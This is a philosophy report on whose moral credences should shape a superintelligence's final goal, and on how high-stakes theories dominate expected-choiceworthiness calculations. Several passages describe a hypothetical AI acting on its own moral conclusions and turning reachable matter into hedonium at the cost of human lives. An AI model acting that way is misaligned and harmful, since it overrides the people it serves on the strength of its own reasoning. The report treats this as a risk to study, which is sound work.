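# Does It Matter Whose Moral Credences Are Used When High-Stakes Theories Dominate Expected Choiceworthiness?

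## Whose moral beliefs could set a superintelligence's goal, and how they enter the calculation

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what a person ought to do that remains even when they know every relevant fact about the world. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal at a pleasant restaurant or on four bed nets that will protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do in each case, but she doesn't know whether she may spend it on herself, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

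AI developers may one day face Alice's problem on a far larger scale. A superintelligence (an AI system with intellectual abilities far beyond those of humans) would need a final goal, and a powerful enough system could remake much of the universe to achieve it. Philosophers disagree about morality as much as anyone else does. No single theory has majority support among them, so most of them must be wrong. Giving the system a goal based on today's most popular theory would therefore probably give it the wrong goal.

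Another approach is for the AI to weigh rival moral theories by how probable each one is and how much is at stake in the decision if it is true, without committing to any one theory. The probabilities have to come from someone, who might be the designers, humanity, or a hypothetical wiser agent. One argument concludes that this choice mostly won't affect the AI's conduct, even though it seems obvious that it would. Stating the argument properly requires some technical setup.

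### Three goals that leave the moral question open

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses several goals of this kind, and three of them matter here. One is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would carry out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they would like to be. The AI would act only where those wishes broadly agree.

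Under the goal that Bostrom calls moral rightness, the AI works out for itself what is morally right and does it. As Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, summarizes the idea, a superintelligence might succeed where humans have so far failed, discover what objective morality requires, and adopt it as its own values. This is attractive if people's wishes, even their improved ones, turn out to be rotten, but it is dangerous because nothing guarantees that morality is good for humanity. If the true theory is hedonistic, the right action is whatever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI might then convert everything it can reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to generate pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains don't generate pleasure efficiently, so everyone would probably die.

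Moral permissibility is Bostrom's less demanding variant. The AI considers only actions that morality permits and picks one that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition would favour.

How far the permissibility goal protects what people care about depends on which moral theory is true. If morality only requires agents to respect a few basic constraints, nearly everything people care about is permissible, and this goal is much kinder to them than the rightness goal. If morality requires agents to do the best they can, only the best action is permissible, so the two goals require the same thing, even if that is producing hedonium. A laboratory choosing between the goals can't know whether morality is this demanding, but it can have a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in the moral theories that require the best action. If that credence is 0.9, the laboratory should expect the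 permissibility clause to protect almost nothing, but if it is 0.1, the laboratory has good reason to include the clause.

The AI would face the same difficulty once it was operating. It could not be certain which moral theory is true, so an AI with the goal of moral rightness would have to act on its best estimate, and an estimate spread over several theories is a set of credences. An AI with the goal of moral permissibility would have to decide how sure it must be that an action is permissible before taking it, since for almost any action there is some theory that forbids it.

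Coherent extrapolated volition may only postpone the problem, even though it concerns wishes and not moral truth. Wiser people could still be morally uncertain, and then their credences would shape what they wished for. In *Superintelligence 24*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's proposals, Katja Grace (2015) asked what a laboratory should do if it could equally easily give its AI humanity's extrapolated volition, moral rightness, or the extrapolated volition of its own staff. When the replies turned to rival versions of humanity's volition, one participant suggested averaging them. Another answered that nobody knows how to weight the versions, so averaging only moves the uncertainty to the choice of weights. That answer seems right, and it applies to every proposal of this kind, because each needs weights that somebody has to supply.

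### Three possible credence holders

In this report, the credence holder is the person, group or idealized agent whose credences enter the calculation. The technical literature tends to pass over who this should be. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a paper on training AI agents to find a compromise between several moral theories, spends half a sentence on it, saying that the credences could come from the system designer's beliefs or from a survey of the relevant stakeholders. The paper keeps the credences fixed throughout its experiments and mentions an agent that revises its own credences from experience only as a direction for later research.

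The case for using the designers' credences is mostly practical. The designers are a small group of existing people, so someone can ask them how much credence they have in Kantian ethics, challenge their answer, show them what it would lead to, and ask again. They will also be held responsible for what the system does, which is some reason to have them act on their own judgement.

The opposing worry is that a handful of people would be setting the terms for everybody. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, asks how an all-purpose AI decision-maker should act when the people it affects disagree about morality. She notes that concern for a just process might rule out any design in which the designer picks her own favourite theory. Supplying credences is milder, because a designer who is 60 per cent confident in utilitarianism still leaves 40 per cent for everything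 else, but it still gives designers power over everyone else. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an encyclopedia-style page on Yudkowsky's ideas, considers a programmer who reasons that all her choices originate in herself anyway, so she might as well declare herself God-Emperor of Earth. It replies bluntly: "you're being a jerk".

The argument for using humanity's credences is legitimacy. Everyone would live under the result, so everyone should have some part in it. People who know that their views count also have less reason to fight over who builds the superintelligence. Using humanity's credences requires combining many people's credences into one set, which is called pooling. The simplest method is averaging. If half of all people have credence 0.8 in some theory and the other half have 0.2, the pooled credence is 0.5.

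However, someone must first decide whose views to include, and infants, future people, animals and digital minds are all hard cases. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that choosing whom to include is a moral decision, as is choosing how to combine the views, so collecting opinions still requires moral judgments. Crowds also do well only at some tasks, and Robinson points out that finding the correct moral theory may be more like finding the correct theory of physics, where a vote would give us folk physics.

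She also distinguishes two ways an AI can use people's moral opinions. It can treat them as votes and look for a fair compromise among them, or it can treat them as evidence about what is true. An AI that treats them as evidence forms its own credences, partly in response to what people believe, so humanity provides information but the credences belong to the AI. The designers still have influence, since they must decide what the AI counts as evidence and how strongly it responds, and Robinson warns that mistakes in those decisions could be catastrophic.

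The beliefs people would have after clearing up their confusions should be more accurate than their current ones, which is a reason to use idealized agents if there is some way to do so. Arbital lists the improvements in Yudkowsky's version: more true beliefs about facts and outcomes, more arguments considered and assessed, and more self-knowledge, with some gain in self-control. The same page uses the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence. They would have asked for personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and current instructions might look as bad to later generations. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gives a related reason for optimism, which is that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans at ethics insofar as ethics is a matter of thinking well.

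A drawback of using an idealized agent's credences is that nobody can ask the agent what it believes, so someone, presumably the AI, has to estimate it. It also isn't obvious that idealized designers and idealized humanity would arrive at the same credences, because the result may depend on whose views the idealization starts from. According to Arbital, a machine that cares only about paperclips would go on making them after any amount of argument, without making any error in reasoning. That example concerns motives more than beliefs, though, and people are vastly more like each other than like that machine.

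For all three candidates, the credences someone has can differ from the credences the evidence supports. A designer who studied under utilitarians might have credence 0.9 in utilitarianism, while her evidence, which includes the fact that equally careful people reject the theory, supports only 0.4. MacAskill and colleagues call the 0.9 an actual credence and the 0.4 an epistemic credence, the one she ought to have. They stay neutral on which should guide her and write that everything in their book could apply either way. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, also stays neutral, but he notices that they later appeal to the credences one "should have", which suggests that they meant epistemic credences, at least at that point.

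If a body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences, then designers and the public have the same epistemic credences when given the same evidence, and much of the disagreement over whose to use disappears before any calculation. An idealized agent would be one whose actual credences match their epistemic credences. If the evidence supports more than one set, as it may well do in ethics, the disagreement remains.

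### The expected choiceworthiness of an option

Next comes the rule that turns credences into a decision. MacAskill and colleagues define choiceworthiness as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. A higher number means stronger reasons. To find the expected choiceworthiness of option $A$, take each theory in turn, multiply the credence in it by the choiceworthiness that $A$ has on that theory, and add up the results:

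$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i \times CW_i(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of $A$ on theory $i$. The credences sum to 1. The rule "maximize expected choiceworthiness" picks the option with the highest total. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023), which criticizes the rule, describes it as the standard treatment of ordinary uncertainty with credence in place of probability and choiceworthiness in place of utility. Robinson calls it currently the most popular rule for decisions under moral uncertainty. Baum and Slavkovik give nearly the same sum for machines, but theirs also runs over the different situations the machine might be in, so it accounts for uncertainty about both facts and morality.

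Baker illustrates the rule with an agent who can avoid some trivial social awkwardness only by lying. The agent has credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology, on which lying is a serious wrong, and 2/3 in classical utilitarianism, on which the lie is slightly better because it spares people a little discomfort. Baker made up the numbers for the example.

| Option | Kantian deontology (credence 1/3) | Classical utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected choiceworthiness |
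|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

For telling the truth, the sum is (1/3)(10) + (2/3)(1) = 4. For lying, it is (1/3)(−100) + (2/3)(2) = −32. So she ought to tell the truth, even though she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that she ought to lie.

The result depends on each theory's stakes, which are the difference in choiceworthiness, on that theory, between the options at hand. In Baker's table the stakes are 110 for Kantian deontology and 1 for utilitarianism. If $p$ is the agent's credence in Kantian deontology and the rest goes to utilitarianism, telling the truth beats lying by $110p - (1 - p)$, or $111p - 1$, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 1/111. Telling the truth therefore wins whether the calculation uses the credences of a convinced Kantian, a utilitarian with 2 per cent credence in Kantian deontology, or a pool of both. Someone with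 no credence in Kantian deontology would lie.

The calculation works the same way for an AI. In Robinson's example, an AI has credence 0.5 that two people are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity. Keeping the money would be very bad if the obligation exists, while giving it away would be only mildly bad if it doesn't. An AI that follows the rule might well decide that they should give.

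All this assumes that the numbers in different columns can be added, which isn't true for many theories. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), which sets up the rule for AI models, distinguishes three kinds of theory: those that measure how much better one option is than another on a scale shared with other theories, those that measure it only on their own scale, and those that only rank the options. The sum works directly only for the first kind. Baker grants, for the sake of argument, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's proposal that many theories do share a scale. Without such a scale, or normalization (rescaling theories so that their values can be added), the right-hand column of the table above could not be calculated.

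### How large the stakes can be

A gap of 110 to 1 is tame. Haggstrom considers a case that is less so. Bostrom had suggested that if a superintelligence were going to turn the accessible universe into hedonium, people might prefer it to leave one galaxy, the Milky Way, as a preserve for humans and their descendants. Since there would still be a hundred billion galaxies of hedonium, almost nothing would be lost in fractional terms. Haggstrom objects that the rest of the universe is the same in both cases, so only the Milky Way counts. The preserve might mean, say, $10^{24}$ thriving beings where there could have been $10^{45}$ even happier ones, and he asks whether choosing it wouldn't be an act of immorality that dwarfs every other on the planet. (He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve.)

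If each being counts as one unit of choiceworthiness, his figures give a theory on which the hedonium is what matters stakes of about $10^{45}$. Suppose a rival theory favours the preserve, with stakes of $10^{24}$. For somebody with a credence of only one in a million in the hedonium theory, that theory contributes $10^{-6} \times 10^{45} = 10^{39}$ to the calculation, which is $10^{15}$ times the most the rival can contribute. The units may not be comparable, and a different choice of units would change the figures. But even these finite figures, which assume a universe of finite size, outweigh most differences of opinion that people are likely to have. A theory is called high-stakes when its stakes in the decision at hand are vastly larger than those of its rivals.

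Large finite stakes of this sort are different from unbounded ones. A theory is bounded if the choiceworthiness of every option must fall between two fixed numbers, and unbounded, as I use the term here, if its stakes have no upper limit. Baker's example of an unbounded theory is a form of consequentialism that ranks options by the expected total welfare of everyone who exists. Each additional happy being makes the world better by the same amount, however many there are already. The stakes are finite in any decision that involves finitely many beings, but they have no upper limit across all possible decisions. A bounded theory with a high upper bound may therefore have larger stakes in a particular decision than an unbounded theory, so knowing that a theory is unbounded doesn't tell us how large its stakes are in that decision.

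An infinite-stakes theory gives some option infinite positive or negative choiceworthiness. Some religious doctrines of heaven and hell are familiar examples, but Baker shows that the total-welfare theory can be one too, because a world with infinitely many happy beings may be infinitely good under that theory. Any positive credence multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the size of the credence makes no difference. If an agent also has some credence in a theory on which the same option is infinitely bad, the sum is undefined and the rule can't be applied. An infinite universe could also remove the stakes. In Katja Grace's discussion, one participant replied to Haggstrom that if the universe is infinite and moral value simply adds up, finite actions make no difference to the total, which would mean that nothing is at stake in what happens to the Milky Way.

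A theory's stakes can also grow without any new facts about galaxies or souls. An amplification of a theory ranks all options exactly as the original does but multiplies all its stakes by a constant. Multiplying Baker's utilitarian column by 1,000 gives telling the truth a choiceworthiness of 1,000 and lying 2,000, so the amplified theory still favours lying. With credence 1/3 in Kantian deontology and 2/3 in amplified utilitarianism, the expected choiceworthiness of telling the truth is 670 and that of lying is 1,300. The decision therefore changes from telling the truth to lying, although the credences haven't changed.

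Considered on its own, an amplified theory is the original theory in smaller units, just as a distance is the same in metres and in millimetres. MacAskill and colleagues explain that when a theory gives only the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness, its numbers can be multiplied by a positive constant, and shifted by another, without changing the theory. The amplified theory is a separate theory only if something outside the two theories fixes how their units compare. Whoever sets that scale can therefore affect the verdict as much as whoever supplies the credences, and possibly more.

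A decision rule is fanatical if it lets tiny credences in high-stakes theories settle what to do. Baker argues that maximizing expected choiceworthiness is fanatical because it requires an agent to follow a theory in which she has very low credence if the stakes on that theory exceed those on its rivals by enough. Baker considers a single agent, as does most of the literature. When several agents could supply the credences, a fanatical rule gives the same verdict whichever agent's credences are used, unless an agent's credence in a high-stakes theory is exactly zero or the agents' theories are put on different common scales. This insensitivity claim is an inference from work by Jacob Ross, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, and by Baker, since nobody appears to have published it as one claim.

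## The argument that it does not matter whose credences are used

Suppose a laboratory must choose between two final goals for a superintelligence. Option X gives every resource the AI can reach to whatever a high-stakes theory, F, ranks highest. If F is a form of hedonism, X fills the universe with hedonium. Option Y preserves humanity and uses the remaining resources for a variety of good things. The only other theory anyone takes seriously is a moderate one, M, on which Y is better.

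Let $d$ stand for M's stakes and $S$ for F's. On M, Y is better than X by $d = 100$ units of choiceworthiness. On F, X is better than Y by $S$ units. The three possible credence holders are the designers, with credence 0.6 in F; humanity, with pooled credence 0.01; and idealized agents, with credence 0.000001. Each has the rest of their credence in M.

All these numbers are invented, and so is their order. Idealized agents might turn out to have the highest credence in F. The example only requires the credences to be far apart, and the designers' credence is 600,000 times that of the idealized agents.

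### How large the stakes have to be

For someone with credence $p$ in F, the expected choiceworthiness of X exceeds that of Y by

$$EC(X) - EC(Y) = pS - (1 - p)d$$

X wins if this difference is positive, which means that $p(S + d)$ must be greater than $d$. Rearranging gives a test that can be written in two ways:

$$p > \frac{d}{d + S} \qquad \text{or, equivalently,} \qquad S > d \times \frac{1 - p}{p}$$

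The fraction $(1 - p)/p$ is the odds against F, so X wins whenever the ratio of F's stakes to M's is greater than those odds. For humanity the odds are 99 to 1, so F's stakes have to be more than 9,900, which is 99 times M's. Doing the same for the other two gives the third column below. The last column gives X's lead over Y when $S$ is a trillion, or $10^{12}$.

| Credence holder | Credence in F | X wins if S is above | X's lead when S = 10¹² |
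|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 0.6 | about 67 | about 600 billion |
| Humanity | 0.01 | 9,900 | about 10 billion |
| Idealized agents | 0.000001 | 99,999,900 | about 1 million |

When $S$ is a trillion, all three choose X. The idealized agents are almost certain that F is false, but X still leads in their calculation by about 10,000 times M's entire stakes. Under the first form of the test, the threshold credence is about one in ten billion. The laboratory no longer needs to know how probable F is, only whether the holder's credence in F is above that threshold.

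Haggstrom's comparison of hedonium with a preserve for humanity has a much larger ratio than a trillion to a hundred, though even those numbers may look rigged. His larger figure was $10^{21}$ times the smaller one, which lowers the threshold to about $10^{-21}$. A theory like F would also have its largest stakes in decisions like choosing a final goal for a superintelligence. If value increases with the number of happy beings, far more depends on how an AI uses every galaxy it can reach than on how Alice spends her £20.

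Spreading the remaining credence over more theories doesn't rescue Y, as long as they are all moderate. If a holder divides it among fifty theories, and Y is better by at most 100 on each, together they contribute at most $(1 - p) \times 100$ in favour of Y. The thresholds in the table are then still high enough for X to win. (A rival whose stakes were as large as F's would be a different matter.)

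The test also applies to Baker's example of fanaticism in a single agent. On a moderate theory the agent's two options have choiceworthiness 10 and 5, and on a fanatical theory they have 5 and 1,000,000. Her credence in the fanatical theory is 0.00001. The first option has an expected choiceworthiness of about 10 and the second about 15, so she has to take the second while being 99.999 per cent sure that it's the wrong one. Here $d$ is 5 and $S$ is 999,995, which makes the threshold credence 0.000005, half of hers. An agent with credence 0.000001 would fall below the threshold and take the first option. Baker's example shows, as intended, that a tiny credence can settle a decision, but it doesn't show that every tiny credence would settle it the same way. If the second option had choiceworthiness 10,000,000 on the fanatical theory, both agents would take it.

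The argument so far assumes that $p$ stays the same as $S$ increases, which someone might doubt. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises to produce an astronomical amount of value if you hand over your wallet. One natural reaction is that bigger promises are less believable. If credence falls in proportion to the size of the promise, their product never grows, and the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Baker treats a very high-stakes moral theory as the mugger's counterpart in ethics.

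The same escape looks much weaker for F, though. Its stakes are large because of how much the universe contains, and discovering more galaxies isn't evidence against hedonism. A designer might reasonably become less confident in F on learning that it recommends replacing humanity with hedonium. But that is one piece of evidence, and it's hard to see why her credence should fall by another factor of ten whenever astronomers find ten times as many galaxies. Baker makes the related point that outlandish factual claims usually do much worse than their ordinary rivals on simplicity and explanatory power, while an amplified moral theory does about as well as the original.

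### What changes when the stakes are infinite

If F is an infinite-stakes theory, multiplying its stakes by any of the three credences gives infinity, and subtracting M's contribution, which is at most 100, still leaves infinity. The three holders therefore reach the same verdict by the same margin, whereas with finite stakes they agreed on the verdict but their margins were very different.

In MacAskill and colleagues' example Doug's Lie, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is almost certain that utilitarianism is true, and on utilitarianism saving the lives has a value of 10 and the harm has a value of -0.01, so lying has a choiceworthiness of 9.99. He also has a very small credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is never permissible. The most natural way to express "never" as a number is to give lying a choiceworthiness of minus infinity. The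 expected choiceworthiness of lying is then also minus infinity, so Doug must let the ten people die. The example sets his credence in absolutism at 1 per cent, but the result is the same "no matter how small" it is.

MacAskill and colleagues present the case as an objection to maximizing expected choiceworthiness, since it seems obvious that Doug should lie. The case also illustrates the insensitivity claim, because Doug could hand the decision to a convinced Kantian or to a utilitarian who gives absolutism one chance in a trillion, and neither would lie if they maximized expected choiceworthiness.

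Baker also considers Chen and Rubio's proposal to use surreal numbers instead of ordinary infinity, but all three holders still choose X. A millionth of ordinary infinity is still infinity, so small and large credences give the same result. With surreal numbers, an infinite payoff $\omega$ behaves more like an ordinary quantity, so half of $\omega$ is less than $\omega$, and $\omega + 1$ is more. F then contributes $0.6\omega$ for the designers and only $0.000001\omega$ for the idealized agents. But both amounts are larger than any finite number, so both outweigh M. The differences in credence would start to matter only if another theory had infinite stakes too.

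### One large number for each credence, but not one for all

The finite and infinite versions of the argument support different conclusions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other. Consider these two statements:

1. For every credence above zero, there is some finite $S$ large enough for X to win.
2. There is some finite $S$ large enough for X to win for every credence above zero.

The two claims are worded almost identically, but only the first is true. It is true because, whatever $p$ is, $S$ can be larger than $d(1 - p)/p$. To see that the second is false, take $S = 10^{12}$ again and consider someone with credence $10^{-11}$ in F. For her, F contributes 10 in favour of X and M contributes almost 100 in favour of Y, so she chooses Y. Increasing $S$ to $10^{15}$ makes her choose X, but someone with credence $10^{-14}$ would still choose Y. The threshold $d/(d + S)$ approaches zero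 as $S$ grows but never reaches it, so for every $S$ some positive credences fall below the threshold.

The usual definition of fanaticism has the form of the first statement. In Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, a fanatic accepts that for any tiny probability and any finite value $v$, there is a finite value $V$ so large that the tiny probability of $V$ is better than the certainty of $v$. The probability comes first, and $V$ can depend on it. Wilkinson discusses ordinary gambles, such as one he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps one chance in $10^{100}$ of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research at any probability above zero. This verdict is of the second kind, and it holds only because the prize is infinite.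 Wilkinson notes that Nick Beckstead, who helped to establish the term, kept "fanaticism" for claims about infinite value and used "recklessness" for something closer to the finite version.

The order of the two phrases makes little practical difference for a lone gambler, because she has one probability and the prize only has to be large enough for that. The order matters a good deal when the question is whose credences to use, because the same $S$ has to be large enough for everyone's credences at once.

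Any actual list of candidates is finite, so one of them has the lowest positive credence in F, and an $S$ large enough for that candidate is large enough for them all. In the example, any $S$ above 99,999,900 makes the three holders unanimous. But nobody can choose $S$. It depends on F and on how much the AI can reach, and even if F is unbounded, its stakes in the laboratory's decision may be too small.

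The finite version therefore shows only that replacing one credence holder with another leaves the verdict at X if both have a credence in F above the threshold $d/(d + S)$. When that threshold is one in ten billion, nearly everyone's credence exceeds it, but the conclusion covers everyone with a positive credence in F only if the stakes are infinite.

### Why it is hard to keep high-stakes theories out

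According to MacAskill and colleagues, Jacob Ross was the first to raise this problem for moral uncertainty, in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006). He argued there that a rational person may, for practical purposes, assume that nihilism is false. If nothing matters, the stakes are zero, so nihilism adds nothing to the comparison between X and Y even for someone who is 99 per cent sure of it. F is the opposite extreme, because the stakes if it is true are so vast that it can decide the comparison even for someone who is 99 per cent sure that it's false.

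Ross gave two possible responses. One was to accept the conclusion, however counterintuitive it seems. The other was to blame the agent's beliefs. On this view her mistake isn't that she follows the fanatical theory but that she has "a positive, non-infinitesimal degree of credence" in a theory whose contribution "swamps that of all other theories". (An infinitesimal is greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number, so multiplying it by an infinite payoff needn't give anything large.)

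Ross was considering one agent, but both responses also affect the choice between credence holders. If the laboratory accepts the conclusion, it gets X from all three. If it adopts the second response, all that matters about a holder's beliefs is whether their credence in F is zero or infinitesimally close to it. Whether someone's credence is 0.6 or 0.01 makes no difference on either response. MacAskill and colleagues reject both but admit that they know of no wholly satisfactory solution. They expect that whatever solves the problem for ordinary gambles will also solve it for moral theories.

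A more direct response is to deny that any acceptable moral theory could have such large stakes. If choiceworthiness had to lie between −1,000 and 1,000 on every theory, F's stakes could be at most 2,000. The designers would still choose X, because their threshold is about 67, but humanity and the idealized agents would choose Y, so it would matter whose credences the laboratory used.

This works only if every live theory is bounded, where a live theory is one that gets included in the calculation. Baker argues that they aren't all bounded, and his first example is the total-welfare theory. For people who find that theory too implausible to count as live, he borrows Bradley Monton's argument about "sweet little orphans". In this argument, a decision benefits so many orphans that its value has almost reached a bounded moral theory's upper limit. If one more orphan would benefit by as much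 as each of the others, the theory counts her benefit for almost nothing, only because so many other children are benefiting too. Monton finds this ethically problematic, because her well-being matters just as much as theirs. Baker agrees, because he thinks the moral importance of a person's well-being doesn't depend on the existence or well-being of anyone else.

The orphans seem to me a good reason to take unbounded theories seriously, but they don't show that an agent has to let such theories determine what she does. Monton himself doesn't draw that conclusion. Wilkinson lists him among the philosophers who would ignore outcomes whose probability is small enough. MacAskill and colleagues also object that bounds make the choiceworthiness of a decision depend oddly on the past. If the happiness of past people counts towards the limit, how much good a charity does today depends partly on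 how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

Views of value other than total welfare also allow unlimited stakes. Wilkinson's list includes prioritarianism (which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off), pure egalitarianism, and the view that only average well-being matters. Even the average has no upper limit if a blissful life can be arbitrarily long, since one such life can raise it above any finite figure. These theories wouldn't all favour the same future, so they don't all strengthen the case for X, but they make it harder to maintain that unbounded stakes come from one eccentric theory that a careful agent could dismiss.

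Defenders of bounds can reply that consequentialists don't have to be totalists, and could hold that more welfare is always better while choiceworthiness only approaches an upper limit. As Baker points out, this adds a bounded theory to the list of theories without removing the unbounded one. Suppose all three holders become 99 per cent confident that, if anything like F is true, it is a bounded version with modest stakes. Their credences in the unbounded version drop to 0.006, 0.0001 and 0.00000001. If the unbounded version's stakes are $10^{12}$, it contributes 10,000 units even for the idealized agents, while M contributes less than 100. All three therefore still choose X.

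Baker also considers an argument that every live moral theory must be bounded. The first premise is that all live moral theories are bounded if and only if every rational person's utility function is bounded. (A utility function measures how strongly someone wants each outcome.) This might hold if a moral theory is, in effect, a claim about which utility function it would be fitting for people to adopt. The second premise is that every rational person's utility function is bounded.

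Baker grants the first premise for the sake of argument and makes two objections to the second. One is that someone who is uncertain about morality can't rule out the total-welfare theory, so if she accepts the first premise, she isn't in a position to assert the second. This seems slightly circular, because a defender of bounds could reply that the two premises rule out the total-welfare theory. The other objection avoids this problem. It seems perfectly rational to value each additional happy day of life as much as the last and to take fair risks to get more of them, and anyone who does so has an unbounded utility function. Baker claims only that this prevents us from being certain of the second premise, which is enough for his purposes because any doubt leaves some credence for unbounded theories.

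Even if each theory has its own limit, that might not be enough to keep the stakes down. MacAskill and colleagues hold that every possible amplification of a theory is a distinct theory. If so, a theory with a limit of 1,000 has an amplified version with a limit of a million, another with a limit of a trillion, and so on without end. Each of these theories has a limit, but no single limit applies to them all. To keep the stakes down, a person would need to have zero credence in every amplified version beyond some point.

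### The shared scale behind the argument

The derivation subtracts M's 100 from F's trillion, which makes sense only if the two theories measure choiceworthiness in the same units. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from less. Suppose you are 50 per cent confident that value is bounded, and you have three options:

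- A gives you 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B gives you 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C gives you one chance in $10^{100}$ of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A, because the odds are the same and the prize is much larger. C is better than B if we should maximize expected value when value is unbounded. So C is better than A, which means that a minuscule chance of infinite value is better than a substantial reward that counts as valuable on the bounded view. The argument also applies to people who have very little credence in fanatical views, because a larger chance of the infinite prize can make up for a smaller credence in the view on which that prize matters.

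Michael O'Connor objected in a comment that the argument treats value as something countable, like apples, and measures it on one scale for every theory. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument needs only particular comparisons, where something good on one view is clearly better than something good on another, and no general exchange rate. I think the reply helps, but "B is better than A" is still a comparison between theories, and someone who rejects all such comparisons has no reason to accept it. Bentham's Bulldog also doubts that the argument could show that deontology dominates consequentialism, because he thinks their units are incommensurable. So this version of the argument may not apply if M is a theory of rights or duties.

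The standard rule uses the value that each theory assigns to an option. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) suggests instead using how much the agent would desire the option, supposing that the theory is true, and argues that the standard approach leads to several problems, including swamping. The two measures could give very different numbers. A designer might accept that, on F, the hedonium future is a trillion units better, and still want it only somewhat more when she supposes that F is true. If the rule used her desires, replacing her with someone else could change $S$ as well as $p$.

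On the standard rule, $S$ is the same for all three holders, but it still depends on how F's units convert into M's. Suppose the laboratory has used the wrong conversion, and F's stakes are really 10 on the scale where M's are 100. That is below even the designers' threshold of 67, so all three holders would still agree, but they would choose Y, and the laboratory would build a different future.

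## Credences of exactly zero

Suppose the designers are certain that F is false. Their credence in F is now 0 instead of 0.6, their credence in M is 1, and the comparison becomes

$$EC(X) - EC(Y) = 0 \times S - 1 \times 100 = -100$$

They choose Y whether $S$ is a thousand or $10^{1000}$. They also choose Y if F has infinite stakes, under the usual convention in probability theory that zero times infinity is zero. Humanity and the idealized agents still choose X when $S$ is a trillion. Lowering a holder's credence from 0.6 to 0.000001 did not change the verdict, but lowering it further to zero reverses it.

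When stakes are infinite, little about a holder's credences matters except which ones are zero. Suppose there is a further theory, G, on which X is infinitely bad. Someone who gives F positive credence and G zero chooses X, and someone who does the opposite chooses Y. Someone who gives both positive credence gets no answer, because the sum is undefined. Only someone who gives both zero credence can decide by M's finite stakes. So among holders who give F or G positive credence, two can get different results only if they rule out different theories.

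F's stakes are enormous, so it can't drop out of the calculation as nihilism does in Ross's argument. Anyone who wants to exclude F has to defend a credence in it of zero or close to zero.

### Whether anyone may rule a moral theory out

MacAskill and colleagues find Ross's second response, that nobody should have more than an infinitesimal credence in a fanatical theory, deeply implausible. They think absolutism about lying is false but deserves some credence. On the standard understanding, having zero credence in a theory means being certain that no evidence could change your mind, and they can easily imagine evidence that should. All our intellectual peers might come to accept absolutism after long reflection, or God might turn out to exist and tell us that it's true.

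Updating on evidence multiplies a person's odds, so it can't raise them from zero. Suppose someone's odds on absolutism are one to a million. She learns that all her peers have converted to it, which she considers a billion times more likely if absolutism is true than if it's false. Her new odds are a thousand to one in favour. If her odds had started at zero, the same evidence would have left them at zero.

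In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) states the general principle of regularity as the norm that a rational agent has zero credence in a proposition only if she is certain that it's false. He finds four main arguments for it and rejects them all.

Stubbornness is one of the four, and his answer to it affects what MacAskill and colleagues say about zero. The usual formula for the credence in $A$ after learning $B$ is

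$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}$$

If $P(A)$ is zero, this gives zero whenever $P(B)$ is positive, and it gives nothing at all when $P(B)$ is zero. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that the formula isn't an adequate analysis of conditional probability. Easwaran points to several alternatives that treat conditional credences as basic. On these, a proposition can rise from zero to any credence, but only if the evidence also had zero credence beforehand. (This also answers another of the four arguments, which says that people couldn't update on a proposition they had given zero credence.)

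It's a little too strong to say that no evidence could move someone from a credence of zero, and MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Hájek disputes the standard view. But their examples still hold. A designer presumably has some positive credence, however small, that her peers will all become absolutists or that she'll hear a voice from heaven. If her credence in absolutism is zero, neither event will change it on anyone's account of conditional probability. Being unmoved by such evidence seems a serious fault in someone whose beliefs will set the goal of a superintelligence.

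Another argument for regularity uses bets. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) assumes that a person's credence fixes the price at which she may buy or sell a bet. If her credence in a proposition is zero, she may sell for nothing a bet that obliges her to pay £1 if the proposition is true. She could then lose money but couldn't gain any. Easwaran replies that credences settle what to do only at prices above or below the fair one. At the fair price, selling and not selling have equal expected value, so she can refuse to sell because she might lose and can't win.

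That reply protects a person with zero credence from foolish bets, but it doesn't help F in the laboratory, because Y leads X by 100 and so the choice isn't a tie. A theory that someone considers possible but gives zero credence has no more influence on her choice than a contradiction has.

The remaining argument is that a credence of zero should mean impossible, because otherwise the numbers would represent a person as no more confident in a real possibility than in a contradiction. Easwaran answers that the numbers are only part of the representation, and that conditional credences, or the set of possibilities itself, can record the difference. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, grants that this proposal ranks possible events above impossible ones but offers a counterexample to it.

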